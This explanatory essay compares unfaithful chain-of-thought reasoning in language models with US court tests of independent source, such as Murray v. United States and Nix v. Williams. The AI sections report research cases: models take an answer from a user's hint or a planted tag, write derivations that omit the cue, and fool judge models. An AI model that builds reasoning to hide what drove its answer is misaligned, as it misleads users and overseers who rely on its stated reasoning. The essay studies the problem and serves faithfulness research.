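# When a Model's Stated Reasoning Is Built to Fit an Answer It Reached Another Way: Court Tests of Independent Source and Tests of Faithful Reasoning

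## What is constructed reasoning, and why does it matter where an answer came from?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out some working, called the chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. Users read it to decide whether to believe an answer, and safety researchers read it to learn what a model is doing. Both assume that the written steps produced the answer, but sometimes they didn't. In constructed reasoning, a model takes its answer from a cue in its input, such as a user's guess or a leaked answer key, and then writes out a legitimate way to reach that answer without mentioning the cue. Police officers sometimes make a similar claim when they find evidence unlawfully and then say that a lawful route also led them to it. Courts in the United States have spent decades working out how to test such claims.

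*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports a case involving Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The researchers gave it a multiple-choice algebra problem, and it answered E, which was wrong. They asked again, adding a line at the end in which the user guesses that the answer is B but isn't sure. This time the model answered B, which was correct, and wrote a clean derivation of B that didn't mention the user's guess.

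The two runs don't prove that the model copied the user and made up the algebra to match. The researchers let the model choose its words with some randomness, so it can answer the same question differently on different tries. When they gave it the problems from this experiment once more, again with no suggestion, it solved 59% of them, so the derivation of B may just have come from a better run.

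The user's guess is a cue (many papers say "hint"), which is something in the input that points to an answer without being a reason for it. The distinction between a cue and a reason isn't always clear, since an expert's opinion is some evidence. But the user's guess is not part of the algebra that the model presents as its grounds.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

A model writes its text one small piece at a time, and each piece becomes input for the next. The chain of thought therefore works as scratch paper, giving the model somewhere to keep intermediate results and more computation to use on the problem. This is why it helps so much with mathematics and logic. But the written steps are not necessarily the ones that produce the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which models solved problems while writing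 only filler dots instead of steps. It also describes evidence that a model can take a shortcut from the question straight to the answer while it follows the step-by-step procedure, with the two routes converging late in the computation.

Faithful reasoning is written reasoning that correctly represents what produced the answer, whether or not the answer is right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst one to give that judge, because it could convince the judge without showing how the program reached its prediction.

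*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be both convincing and correct without being faithful, if the model reached the same conclusion some other way. A reader who checks everything that can be checked in such an explanation will find nothing wrong.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, and that the three sides add up to 30. If someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt, the model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from. Anyone who adds up the sides will catch that error. But if the added line gives the correct total, 30, the model can write exactly the same steps whether it did the sum or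 copied the answer, so checking the arithmetic won't show which it did.

Barez and colleagues ask four things of a faithful explanation:

- The steps must matter. If you can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step was idle.
- The conclusion must depend on the reasoning, and not on some ulterior factor.
- The explanation must be complete, in that it discloses every critical cause. It need not list every internal computation.
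- The steps should be sound by normal standards of logic.

They are inconsistent about soundness, calling it "not a strict requirement" but then counting it among the jointly necessary conditions. It is better left out, because a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately.

Completeness is the disputed requirement. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that omits a cue may be merely incomplete, because a few lines of prose can't describe everything that happens in a network. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that every explanation is an approximation that loses something, so faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Both points are fair, but some omissions can still be worse than others, and leaving out what determined the answer is one of the worst.

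### Four histories of one derivation

At least four different histories could lie behind the derivation of B.

1. The cue had no effect. The model solved the problem, and would have written much the same thing if the user had kept quiet.
2. The cue fixed the answer, and the text is decoration. The model was going to answer B whatever the algebra came to.
3. The cue tilted the steps. The model did get to B by way of its algebra, but the user's guess made it a little likelier, at each choice, to write something that favoured B.
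4. The model used the cue and acknowledged it.

Barez and colleagues retell a case in which a model's stated reasoning appears to be decoration. Someone gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem and added that the answer was 4. The model produced a multi-step derivation that ended in 4. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

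Tilting is less familiar, but it may describe many of the published examples better. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied 40 questions on which a line about a professor's opinion made a particular wrong answer more likely by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the professor's answer without mentioning the professor, and measured how far each successive sentence pushed the model towards that answer. Usually no single sentence accounted for most of the effect. Instead, small effects added up over the whole text, which they call "nudged reasoning". The model also wrote "Wait", a word that often comes just before it reconsiders, 30% less often when it had a hint. The study covers one model and a set of hand-picked traces, so it shows that tilting happens but gives little evidence of how common it is.

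The LessWrong post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* illustrates the idea with rough numbers. A sentence that supports some answer might have a 5% chance of appearing without a hint and a 10% chance with one. Such text looks so normal because the model might well have written each sentence without the hint.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, illustrates the acknowledged cue with a student who gets a note with the answer just before an exam. The student is being honest if they write that they chose A partly because of the note, but may not be if they write out a solution and leave the note out. Researchers call acknowledging the cue verbalization, and models do it only some of the time. Of the four histories, only the acknowledged cue is visible in the written reasoning.

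Constructed reasoning covers both decoration and tilting, but they aren't equally unfaithful. Decoration fails nearly everything on Barez and colleagues' list. Where the cue tilted the steps, the answer did depend on them, so a reader learns something true about how the model reached its answer, but not why it took those steps rather than others.

Nobody can read a history off the finished text, so experimenters begin with something they can observe, which is what the model answers when the cue is gone. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, ask each question with and without a cue and sort the results:

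| Kind of answer | Without the cue | With the cue | Their term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-driven | Some other answer | The cue's answer | Motivated |
| Coinciding | The cue's answer | The cue's answer | Aligned |
| Resisting | Some other answer | The same other answer | Resistant |

Occasionally a model drops its original answer for a third option that the cue didn't point to. Resisting answers are easy to spot because they don't match the cue. It is hard to tell cue-driven answers from coinciding ones using only a single run with the cue present.

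These categories don't neatly match the histories, because the categories describe what would have happened without the cue and the histories describe what happened with it. A cue-driven answer may or may not come with an acknowledgement. A coinciding answer might still come partly from the cue, as when a student who knows the answer copies it from the note to save time. The sorting also depends on how the model runs. Mirtaheri and Belkin have it always choose its most likely next word, which removes most of the luck from the comparison. Angdembay and colleagues left the randomness in, so their example could be a cue-driven answer or a lucky second attempt.

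### Why a valid argument doesn't settle it

An argument's validity depends on its steps and conclusion, not on how it was produced. The same derivation is equally valid whether a model worked it out, filled in the steps from a leaked answer or found it in a textbook, so a test of validity doesn't measure where the answer came from.

If the user suggests a wrong answer and the model argues for it, the argument must go wrong somewhere, and a careful reader could find the flaw. But the flaw doesn't show that the model built its argument to fit the user's cue, because models also make honest mistakes all the time, and those contain flaws too. When the cue is right, as in the algebra problem, there may be no flaw to find.

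Readers often miss a flaw even when it is present in the reasoning. The *nudged reasoning* post describes informal tests in which other models looked for the error in reasoning that a hint had pushed towards a wrong answer. Smaller models consistently saw nothing wrong. Much stronger ones often agreed with the flawed logic, although they could easily answer the same question when given it alone. Mirtaheri and Belkin report a similar case, in which Qwen-3-8B, another small open model, answered A to a science question, then switched to B when a tag in the prompt marked B as correct. A second model read the whole exchange and a description of the planted tag, and judged that the tag had not driven the answer.

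Jacovi and Goldberg had a general reason to expect this. They argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Readers' verdicts instead measure plausibility. This argument is a little too strong for chains of thought, since Angdembay and colleagues found that a model acting as judge can sort faithful from unfaithful reasoning better than chance. But such a judge can't be relying on validity alone.

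### Why the origin of an answer matters

If an argument is valid and its premises are true, then for some purposes it doesn't matter how the model arrived at it. For example, a mathematical proof that passes a complete check is still a proof, even if the model had seen a leaked answer.

People usually check one answer, or a handful, and then rely on the model for the next thousand. They need to know whether the process that produced the answers they checked will keep working. A model that solved the problem has a fair chance of solving the next one, but a model that took the answer from a cue will do well only while cues keep appearing and are correct. For example, if an exam's answer key leaked into a model's instructions, the model might score 95% and write a tidy solution to every question, but neither the score nor the solutions would show how well it would do without the key.

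Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured what happens when the cue is wrong. They put biasing features into prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the worked examples before the question all had "(A)" as their answer. When the bias pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 difficult reasoning tasks, and the models often wrote explanations supporting the wrong answers. Both models are obsolete, so the size of the drop isn't evidence about current ones, but a model of any age that follows a wrong cue will give a wrong answer.

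The source of an answer matters for fairness as well as accuracy, and a cue can influence a model without anyone planting it. In another experiment from the *nudged reasoning* post, a model judged job applications, and the applicant's apparent ethnicity and gender changed how often it wrote that the person was too senior for a mid-level role. That is a legitimate concern to raise about an applicant, but not if the model raises it more often for some names than for others, and no single assessment will show that pattern. The practice would be objectionable even if every hire turned out well, because a name is an improper ground for the decision.

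### The same question in court

Courts have a version of this problem with evidence. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant before they enter a private space to look for evidence. A warrant is an order from a magistrate that permits a search of a particular place for particular things. The magistrate is a judicial officer who must be neutral and take no part in the investigation. According to Michigan Courts' *Initiating the Search Warrant Process*, an officer first files an affidavit, a sworn written statement of the facts that justify the search, and the magistrate then decides whether those facts amount to probable cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* (2026) describes probable cause as a "fair probability" that the search will turn up what the police are looking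 for. The search doesn't have to be more likely than not to succeed.

If the police break these rules, the exclusionary rule usually bars the prosecution from using at trial what the police found. UNC School of Government's *The Exclusionary Rule and its Discontents* (2025) says the rule also covers evidence "derived from" an unconstitutional search, so a ledger that the police find lawfully on Friday may be inadmissible if an unlawful search on Monday led them to it. Lawyers call this influence of an unlawful search on later evidence taint. The rule has exceptions, including one for officers who relied in good faith on a warrant that turned out to be defective.

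The exclusionary rule is odd, and useful for comparison, because the evidence it excludes is usually sound. In *Stone v. Powell* (1976), the Supreme Court described the physical evidence at stake as "typically reliable" and often the best information available about the defendant's guilt. An illegal search does not change what the police found, such as drugs. The Court keeps the rule anyway because, according to the official summary of the decision, exclusion removes the incentive to ignore the Fourth Amendment. An older reason goes back to *Weeks v. United States* (1914), in which police had taken a man's private papers from his home in searches without a warrant. According to Justia's *Development of the Exclusionary Rule*, a unanimous Court held that convictions obtained in this way "should find no sanction" in the judgments of the courts.

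Judges and users of language models have different reasons for asking where something came from. A judge may exclude evidence that everyone believes, to discourage the next unlawful search. A user distrusts a cue-driven answer mainly because the next one may be wrong. The example of the applicant's name is closer to the judge's case. In all three cases, though, closely inspecting the evidence or answer doesn't show where it came from.

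Suppose officers enter a garage without a warrant and see a stack of stolen televisions. The next morning, one of them writes an affidavit that leaves out the earlier entry and relies on a neighbour's tip. The tip is genuine and is enough for probable cause, so the magistrate signs the warrant, and the officers go back and seize the televisions. Every line of the affidavit is true, and it justifies the search, much as the algebra justified B. But it doesn't show whether the officers would have applied for a warrant if they hadn't already looked inside. A court can admit the televisions if the warrant was an independent source, meaning a lawful route that didn't depend on the earlier entry. To decide that, the court has to find out what led the officers to seek the warrant.

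## What do courts ask when police claim a second, lawful source?

The idea that a lawful second source can make evidence admissible is almost as old as the exclusionary rule. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes set it out in *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920). He wrote that the government may not make any use of what it learns through an unlawful search, even as a lead. But he added that the facts don't become "sacred and inaccessible", and that if the government also learns them from an independent source, it can prove them like any others.

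The leading decision is now the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. United States* (1988), in which Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that judges had used "independent source" in two senses. Suppose officers learn facts x and y by entering a house unlawfully, and learn fact z some other way. In the looser sense, z has an independent source because the entry played no part in finding it. In the stricter sense, which was Holmes's, x and y have an independent source if the officers learn them again by lawful means. The stricter sense covers the harder cases, which are the ones that resemble constructed reasoning because the improper and proper routes lead to the same result.

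*Segura v. United States* (1984) was about fact z. As Graveline recounts in *Fourth Amendment* (1988), drug agents arrested Segura in the lobby of his apartment building, took him upstairs and entered his apartment without a warrant. They saw a scale, jars of lactose and many small cellophane bags. Two agents stayed there while others sought a warrant, and a full search 19 hours later turned up almost three pounds of cocaine and records of drug sales. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence first found in that search because the agents already had all the information they used to get the warrant before they entered the apartment. It didn't rule on the scale and the bags, which they had seen before the search.

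In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), Iowa police were driving a suspect in the disappearance of a ten-year-old girl across the state. They had promised his lawyer not to question him, but on the way one of them said the girl deserved a Christian burial, and the suspect led them to her body. The officer's remarks violated the suspect's right to a lawyer. More than 200 volunteers were already searching the area, and they stopped only because he had shown the police where to go. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence about the body because the volunteers would have found the body anyway. Lawyers call this rule inevitable discovery.

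The later cases all rest on the Court's reasoning in *Nix* that the police should end up where they would have been if they had done nothing wrong. The prosecution would be better off than that if it could use evidence it had only because of the violation, and worse off if it lost evidence the police would have had anyway. A judge therefore has to compare the actual investigation with the same investigation without the violation. Researchers make a similar comparison when they take a cue out of a prompt and run the model again, but a judge can't rerun an investigation.

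### The warehouse

On April 6, 1983, federal agents watched Michael Murray and James Carter drive a truck and a camper into a warehouse in South Boston. When the two men drove out about 20 minutes later, the agents could see a tractor-trailer inside with a long, dark container on it. Murray and Carter handed their vehicles over to other drivers. Agents followed and arrested those drivers and found marijuana in both vehicles.

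Several agents then forced their way into the warehouse without a warrant. Nobody was there, but they saw many bales wrapped in burlap. They left the bales in place, watched the building and applied for a warrant. Their application mentioned neither the forced entry nor the bales. A magistrate issued the warrant at 10:40 p.m., about eight hours after the break-in, and the agents immediately went back in and seized 270 bales of marijuana and notebooks listing customers.

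Murray and Carter argued that the independent source doctrine should cover only evidence that police first find in a lawful search. Otherwise, they said, officers would routinely break in to check for evidence before seeking a warrant. Officers who found nothing would avoid the trouble of getting a warrant, and those who found something could then get one and still use the evidence.

The Court disagreed by four votes to three. Scalia wrote that an officer who already has probable cause would be foolish to break in first, because he would then have to convince a trial court that the break-in affected neither his decision to seek a warrant nor the magistrate's decision to grant it. An officer without probable cause gains nothing either, since he can't use what he sees to get a warrant. This is a reasonable answer as long as trial courts are hard to convince.

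The majority then held that a search under a warrant is not an independent source in either of two situations:

- What the agents saw when they broke in "prompted" them to apply for the warrant.
- The agents gave the magistrate information from that entry, and it "affected his decision to issue the warrant".

The prompting question is whether what the officers saw led them to seek the warrant. In *Murray* it was the only question left, because the magistrate had never heard about the bales, so they couldn't have influenced his decision.

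The appeals court was "absolutely certain" that the break-in had contributed nothing to the warrant. But the U.S. Supreme Court noted that no trial judge had found that the agents would have sought a warrant if they had not gone in first, and the government conceded this. The trial judge had found that the agents went in partly to stop anyone destroying evidence. That might mean they already planned to get a warrant for it, but the majority thought the inference too uncertain and sent the case back for a finding on that question.

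The fact that the agents didn't mention the bales in their warrant application did not establish that the warrant was independent of their entry. Agents who had never entered the warehouse would not have mentioned the bales, but neither would agents who had entered and wanted to hide it. Some investigators build a second, clean trail of evidence to conceal the first, a practice called parallel construction. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the user's guess is ambiguous in the same way.

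### Which comparison to make

To answer the prompting question, a judge has to imagine that events had gone differently. The majority and Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented, disagreed about which event to change. Marshall asked whether the officers would have come straight back with a warrant even if their first entry had turned up nothing. The majority replied in a footnote that this was irrelevant, and that a judge should ask whether the officers would have sought the warrant if they had never entered.

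The two approaches can give opposite results. Suppose the officers in the example of the stolen televisions had decided to apply for a warrant because of the neighbour's tip, but one got impatient and entered the garage while another was looking for a form. They would have applied if he had stayed outside, but would have gone home if he had gone in and found only a lawnmower. On the majority's approach the televisions are admissible, because the officers would have got them without the break-in, while on Marshall's they are not, because the officers were using the break-in to decide whether a warrant was worth the trouble.

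Marshall's version addresses a real problem. An officer who looks first is doing just what Murray's lawyers complained about, and a rule that ignores this gives him less reason to stay outside. But the majority's version fits the principle from *Nix* better. If the police hadn't broken in, they would still have found the televisions in the garage, so excluding the televisions leaves the police worse off than if they had obeyed the law.

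Experimenters testing models face the same choice. They can delete the user's guess or change it to point to a different answer. Deleting it corresponds to the majority's approach and shows whether the model needed the guess to reach that answer. Changing it is also useful, but it tests how easily the model can be led. A model might solve a problem correctly without a suggestion and still adopt a user's wrong one.

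### Striking out what the police shouldn't have known

The warrant application in *Murray* was unusual in containing no illegally obtained information. The Alameda County District Attorney's *Chapter 61*, from a manual for California prosecutors, explains that the doctrine comes up mainly when an affidavit contains some information that the police obtained illegally. A court then has to decide what it means for that information to have "affected" the magistrate's decision. Read literally, this would require the court to find out what that particular magistrate was thinking.

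Most courts have avoided that inquiry. They cross out the unlawfully obtained facts and ask whether the rest of the affidavit would still justify the search, which is called the redaction question. Courts were already doing this before *Murray*. They borrowed the method from *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a Supreme Court case about false statements in officers' affidavits.

A good example is *United States v. Restrepo* (1992), from the Fifth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts. Agents in Houston suspected drug dealing at one house and had connected it to a second, where Luis Pulido was staying. A woman answered the door of the second house, said that only she and her children were home, and refused to let them search. They went in anyway, calling it a "security sweep", and found Pulido in an upstairs bathroom. One of the agents then put all of this in an affidavit and got a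 warrant.

The trial judge excluded everything from the second search because the government hadn't shown that the magistrate ignored the tainted part of the affidavit. The appeals court held that this was the wrong test and redacted the affidavit itself. It had to remove conclusions as well as observations. Without the sweep, for example, the agent couldn't have known that the woman was lying about who was home, or described Pulido as "hiding".

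The remaining evidence included an informant's tip about the first house, a neighbour's account of cars repeatedly entering and leaving its garage, and electricity records that linked the two addresses. Agents had also watched Pulido make and take a series of calls on public telephones. They had a ledger and a wallet that drew a reaction from a drug-sniffing dog, both from a car that the driver had let them search. Two of the three judges thought this was enough for probable cause. The third thought it was at least a close question and would have left it to the trial judge.

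The California Supreme Court considered the literal reading of *Murray* in *People v. Weiss* (1999). An officer had walked behind Carl Weiss's house without justification and seen equipment for growing marijuana, and the warrant affidavit mentioned it. Weiss conceded that the officers would have sought a warrant anyway, but argued that the trial court also had to find that the equipment hadn't influenced the magistrate who issued the warrant. Another California court had read *Murray* that way ten years earlier and suggested that prosecutors might call the magistrate as a witness.

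The justices unanimously rejected this. They reasoned that the phrase about affecting the magistrate wasn't needed to decide *Murray*, where the magistrate had heard nothing improper. They thought the Supreme Court was unlikely to have overturned the usual practice without mentioning it. They also thought it would be strange to treat a true statement that police obtained illegally more harshly than a deliberate lie, which a court only disregards under *Franks*.

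The California Court of Appeal, whose decision the higher court affirmed, made a more practical argument. A magistrate is supposed to consider everything in the affidavit together. One who did so would have to testify that every significant fact affected the decision, so asking the magistrate would accomplish very little.

That argument shows that the literal test would exclude a lot of evidence, but some courts have accepted that result. The California opinion lists seven federal circuits and courts in 13 states that redacted, and a handful that didn't. Tennessee's highest court, for instance, had held that the independent source doctrine doesn't apply if the police gave the magistrate tainted information.

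Redaction also has courts decide whether an edited document meets a legal standard, whereas *Murray* seems to require them to determine what influenced a real person. The two tests will usually give the same result, since magistrates are supposed to issue warrants when there is probable cause. But a cautious magistrate might have turned down a redacted affidavit that a reviewing court later finds just sufficient.

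The California Court of Appeal acknowledged some force in the objection that an officer who already has probable cause has "nothing to lose" by searching illegally to make sure, and even by putting what he finds in the affidavit. The state's Supreme Court replied that he loses the benefit of the doubt courts normally give a warrant, because the magistrate never saw the version of the affidavit they are reviewing. This penalty is fairly mild, since it matters only when the remaining facts are borderline.

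### What moved the officers

If an affidavit still supports a warrant after redaction, the officers could have obtained one lawfully, but they might not have asked for it. In *Restrepo*, the Fifth Circuit therefore sent the case back even though the redacted affidavit had passed, so that the trial judge could decide whether the sweep had prompted the agents to seek the warrant. The court quoted Wayne LaFave, who wrote a standard treatise, on the practice this requirement targets. In a "confirmatory search", officers look first to see whether a warrant will be worth the effort.

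Some courts have overlooked whether an earlier search prompted the police to seek a warrant. In *Tatum v. State* (2024), a deputy was looking for someone who had been filming a young woman through her bedroom window. He stopped a man nearby, took his phone when the man seemed to be deleting something, and watched a video on it without a warrant. An affidavit for a search warrant later described the video. The trial court struck out the description and found that what remained was enough for probable cause. The Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously set that decision aside because the trial court hadn't considered whether watching the video led the police to apply for the warrant.

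The Georgia court also resolved an ambiguity in *Murray*. The footnote about Marshall's test treats two questions as the same: whether the officers would have sought the warrant without the entry, and whether the entry had "any effect in producing the warrant". The answers can differ. Suppose that officers have a strong tip and would have applied on Thursday, but they see the televisions on Monday and apply that night. Seeing the televisions had an effect, because they applied sooner, but they would have applied without it. The Georgia justices chose the first, more forgiving formulation, under which the unlawful search didn't prompt the warrant if the state would have sought it anyway.

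This choice means that a court can admit evidence even when the unlawful search played some part in what the officers actually did. Similarly, a model's coinciding answer may still have come partly from the cue.

Occasionally the police can nearly rerun the investigation. The Georgia court described an earlier case in which, after a judge threw out the first warrant, the state gave an edited case file to a new investigator who had no particular knowledge of the evidence already found. The new investigator then obtained a second warrant and found similar evidence. According to the list in *Weiss*, Pennsylvania's highest court had gone further by 1996, requiring a source independent of both the tainted evidence and the investigators who carried out the illegal search. This rule is much stricter than the one in *Murray*, where the agents who saw the bales could go back for them.

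When the same officers apply for the warrant, the court has to decide what motivated them. The Fifth Circuit called this a "subjective" inquiry, unlike the objective question of whether the redacted affidavit establishes probable cause. The California Supreme Court likewise read *Murray* as requiring that the police "subjectively would have sought the warrant". But direct evidence of motive is rare, so judges must infer it from the circumstances. In *Restrepo*, the appeals court suggested looking at exactly what the agents had learned from the sweep and how much it added to what they already knew. It also noted that they had applied for warrants on two other houses at the same time, which makes it more likely that they would have included Pulido's anyway.

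Courts can also consider when police decided to seek the warrant. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. August* (2025), officers in Louisiana answered a call about gunshots and found spent shell casings in Kirk August's backyard. They arrested him, swept his house and searched his car, and found a magazine for a gun and ammunition. They formally requested a warrant only after that. August argued that the magazine and ammunition must have prompted the request.

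The trial court found instead that the officers had made up their minds after seeing the casings and before finding anything else, and the appeals court upheld that finding. It noted that they already had probable cause by then, that they arrested August immediately, and that they described the sweep as a way to secure the house while they waited for a warrant. This evidence isn't very strong, because part of it is the officers' own account, but an appeals court overturns a finding of fact only for clear error.

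The same opinion shows how unusual it is for judges to ask about motive, as they did on the question of independent source. When the court turned to the separate exception for good-faith reliance on a defective warrant, it described the inquiry as "strictly objective" and wouldn't consider evidence that some of the officers disliked August.

The prosecution sometimes loses because of the officers' motive for seeking a warrant. In *United States v. Siciliano* (2009), the First Circuit upheld a decision to exclude evidence because the trial judge had found that drug agents wouldn't have sought their warrant if they hadn't first swept the premises.

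The Seventh Circuit has made it easier for the government to show that an unlawful search didn't prompt police to seek a warrant. Its August 2026 opinion, reproduced in full in law.co's *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026), concerned a state agent in Wisconsin who had received four reports from Microsoft and Google. The companies' systems had matched images from one internet address to known images of child sexual abuse. The agent opened the images without a warrant and described them in his affidavit. The court struck out the descriptions and found probable cause in the rest of the affidavit, which included the companies' record of reliability, an incriminating file name and an old police report about Braun.

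On the agent's motive, the judges quoted their court's earlier reasoning that once an officer has probable cause, it is hard to see how an extra illegal search would change his desire to look. They concluded that the agent would have applied for the warrant anyway, calling this "a short logical leap". The trial judge hadn't based his ruling on motive, but the appeals judges decided the question themselves instead of sending the case back.

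They were probably right about this agent, since an investigator with four such reports is unlikely to drop the matter, but the general reasoning is weaker. If probable cause is enough to show that officers would have applied for a warrant anyway, then an affidavit that still shows probable cause after redaction will nearly always pass the prompting question too, and that question adds little to the *Murray* test. The agents in *Murray* also had strong lawful grounds, after finding marijuana in two vehicles that had just left the warehouse, and the Supreme Court still required a finding about what they would have done. Scalia's answer about incentives also depended on officers having a hard time persuading a trial court, and they won't if judges infer motive from probable cause.

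The courts therefore disagree more about how much they can infer from the strength of the case than about whether motive is subjective. The Fifth Circuit treats the issue as a question of fact, while the Georgia court calls it a mixed question of fact and law.

### When both answers favour the police

An unlawful search can help the police in ways that neither question covers. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces case *United States v. Armour* (2026), military investigators had seized an airman's phone and tablet in February 2022 using affidavits that contained a false statement, and a military judge excluded what they found. In March 2025 the investigators submitted an accurate affidavit, got a new authorization and searched the same devices again. The judge found that nothing from the unlawful search had prompted the new request or reached the officer who approved it. He still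 excluded the evidence again, because he thought the grounds for searching would have gone stale over three years if the government hadn't kept the devices.

The appeals court held that he should have stopped after answering both questions from *Murray*. In that case, the Supreme Court had already rejected the idea that police must return an object before they can lawfully seize it again. The appeals court also found no evidence in the record that the grounds for a search would have gone stale, and added that the investigators couldn't lawfully have returned devices they knew contained such material.

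This is hard to reconcile with the principle that the police shouldn't benefit from a violation. Without the unlawful seizure, Armour would have kept his devices for three more years, and the court accepted that evidence of his use in 2021 would probably have disappeared. The investigators knew what was on the devices only because they had searched them unlawfully.

The court also left undecided whether an earlier search of a house in South Carolina tainted the 2025 authorization. That search had turned up packages addressed to Armour, and the new affidavit relied on them. A source is independent only of a particular violation, so if the house search was also unlawful, the authorization could be independent of the 2022 seizure and still be tainted by that search.

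Colorado judges were more willing to look beyond the two questions. In *People v. d'Estree* (2024), police had two successive warrants for a murder suspect's phone, and the first was invalid. The second would have qualified as an independent source, but the police unlocked the phone with a PIN they had discovered during the first search. The Colorado Court of Appeals therefore held that the trial judge should have excluded the evidence.

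### Evidence without an independent source

The prosecution in *d'Estree* also argued inevitable discovery. Unlike independent source, that rule applies when the lawful route never reached the evidence. In *Nix*, the volunteers hadn't found the girl's body, and the court had to be satisfied that they would have. In *Murray*, the court treated inevitable discovery as an extension of independent source. It reasoned that it would be senseless to admit the evidence when the volunteers had been called off, but exclude it if they had kept going and found the body.

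The Colorado prosecutors argued that the second warrant allowed the police to try one PIN after another, and that this was bound to work eventually. According to midpage's case summary, *People v. d'Estree* (2024), the court rejected the argument because the police had used the PIN they already had instead, and no lawful attempt was under way when they first broke the law. In *Nix*, by contrast, volunteers were already out searching. Colorado Politics (2024) reported that one judge noted in a separate opinion that guessing the PIN could take up to 11 years.

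Under the attenuation rule, courts admit evidence whose link to the unlawful act has become weak enough to disregard, even if the police had no second, lawful source for it. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), as Graveline recounts, officers arrested a man unlawfully, and a court released him. Several days later he came back voluntarily and made a statement, which the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution to use. The Court asked whether the police had obtained the statement by exploiting the arrest. It said that the statement couldn't be excluded merely because he might never have made it without the arrest.

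In *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), the Court told judges to weigh how much time passed between the violation and the evidence, whether anything significant happened in between, and how deliberate or flagrant the misconduct was. It applied these factors in *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), in which an officer unlawfully stopped a man leaving a suspected drug house. The officer found an existing warrant for the man's arrest over a traffic matter, arrested him on it, and found methamphetamine in his pockets. Only minutes had passed between the stop and the search, which favoured excluding the drugs, but the Court admitted them, mainly because the warrant predated the stop and had nothing to do with it. The stop still led the officer to the drugs, and the prosecution didn't have to show that he would have found them without it.

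## Who has to prove independence, and what counts as proof?

In the example of the stolen televisions, the prosecution has to persuade the judge that the neighbour's tip, and not the look inside the garage, led the officers to seek a warrant. It generally has to prove independence by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that independence is more likely than not. If the judge can't decide either way, the prosecution loses.

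The government carries this burden partly because it is asking for an exception to a rule that its own officers broke. It also has nearly all the information. The defendant wasn't present when the officers decided to apply for a warrant, and usually can't say why they did.

The Supreme Court set the standard in *Nix*, the inevitable discovery case. It declined to require clear and convincing evidence, which falls between a preponderance and proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because it didn't want to make it harder to put sound evidence before a jury. It also thought judges could avoid speculation by relying on "demonstrated historical facts capable of ready verification or impeachment". There were many such facts in *Nix*, since volunteers were already searching and the agent in charge could explain how he was dividing up the map.

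Justice William Brennan dissented, wanting the higher standard because a judge who decides what searchers would have found is making a finding about something that never happened. His worry applies equally to the prompting question in *Murray*.

### Whether to take the officers' word

In *Murray*, Scalia argued that officers wouldn't break in before getting a warrant because they would then have a hard time proving in court that the warrant was independent of the break-in. Marshall, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, thought this would be easy because the officers control everything the trial judge will look at. They can leave the break-in out of the warrant application, as the agents in *Murray* did, and testify that they always meant to get a warrant. Nobody else can give direct evidence of what they intended, so the defendant can do little except argue that the judge shouldn't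 believe them.

Marshall also asked whose intention counts. A supervisor may plan to get a warrant while the officer who forces the door has no such plan.

His solution was to borrow the phrase from *Nix* and require historical facts that a court can check. He found none in *Murray* that helped the government. The agents hadn't begun an affidavit before they broke in, and the agent supervising the FBI's part said they hadn't even discussed a warrant. The same team carried out both searches, and the agent who wrote the affidavit had been inside the warehouse.

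The majority replied in a footnote that trial judges don't have to accept officers' assurances, and that the doctrine won't apply where the facts make those assurances "implausible". But it rejected a rule that would exclude evidence whenever the police couldn't point to a checkable fact, such as a warrant application made before they went in.

The two sides would probably agree about an officer whose story the record contradicts, and about one who had already applied for the warrant. They differ when the record neither supports nor contradicts the officer's story. The majority would let the judge believe the officer, while Marshall would exclude the evidence.

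The majority's position fits ordinary practice, because courts often rely on uncorroborated testimony. But these officers have a stake in the result, and they are describing what they would have done in circumstances that never arose, so they could be wrong even if they are honest. Marshall's rule has a drawback too, since it would exclude evidence in some cases where the officers would have applied for a warrant but had written nothing down.

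Graveline sided with the majority, arguing that courts should also consider the circumstances of the unlawful search and the officers' good faith. The circumstances are certainly relevant, but good faith is less useful to a judge, since officers who break in honestly believing that someone is destroying evidence may still seek a warrant because of what they see.

Marshall thought independence was clearest when a separate line of investigation, shielded from anything learned in the illegal search, lawfully found the same evidence. Nobody then has to judge what the first officers intended. He added that admitting such evidence would do little to encourage illegal searches, because officers planning one couldn't count on a separate team finding the same thing.

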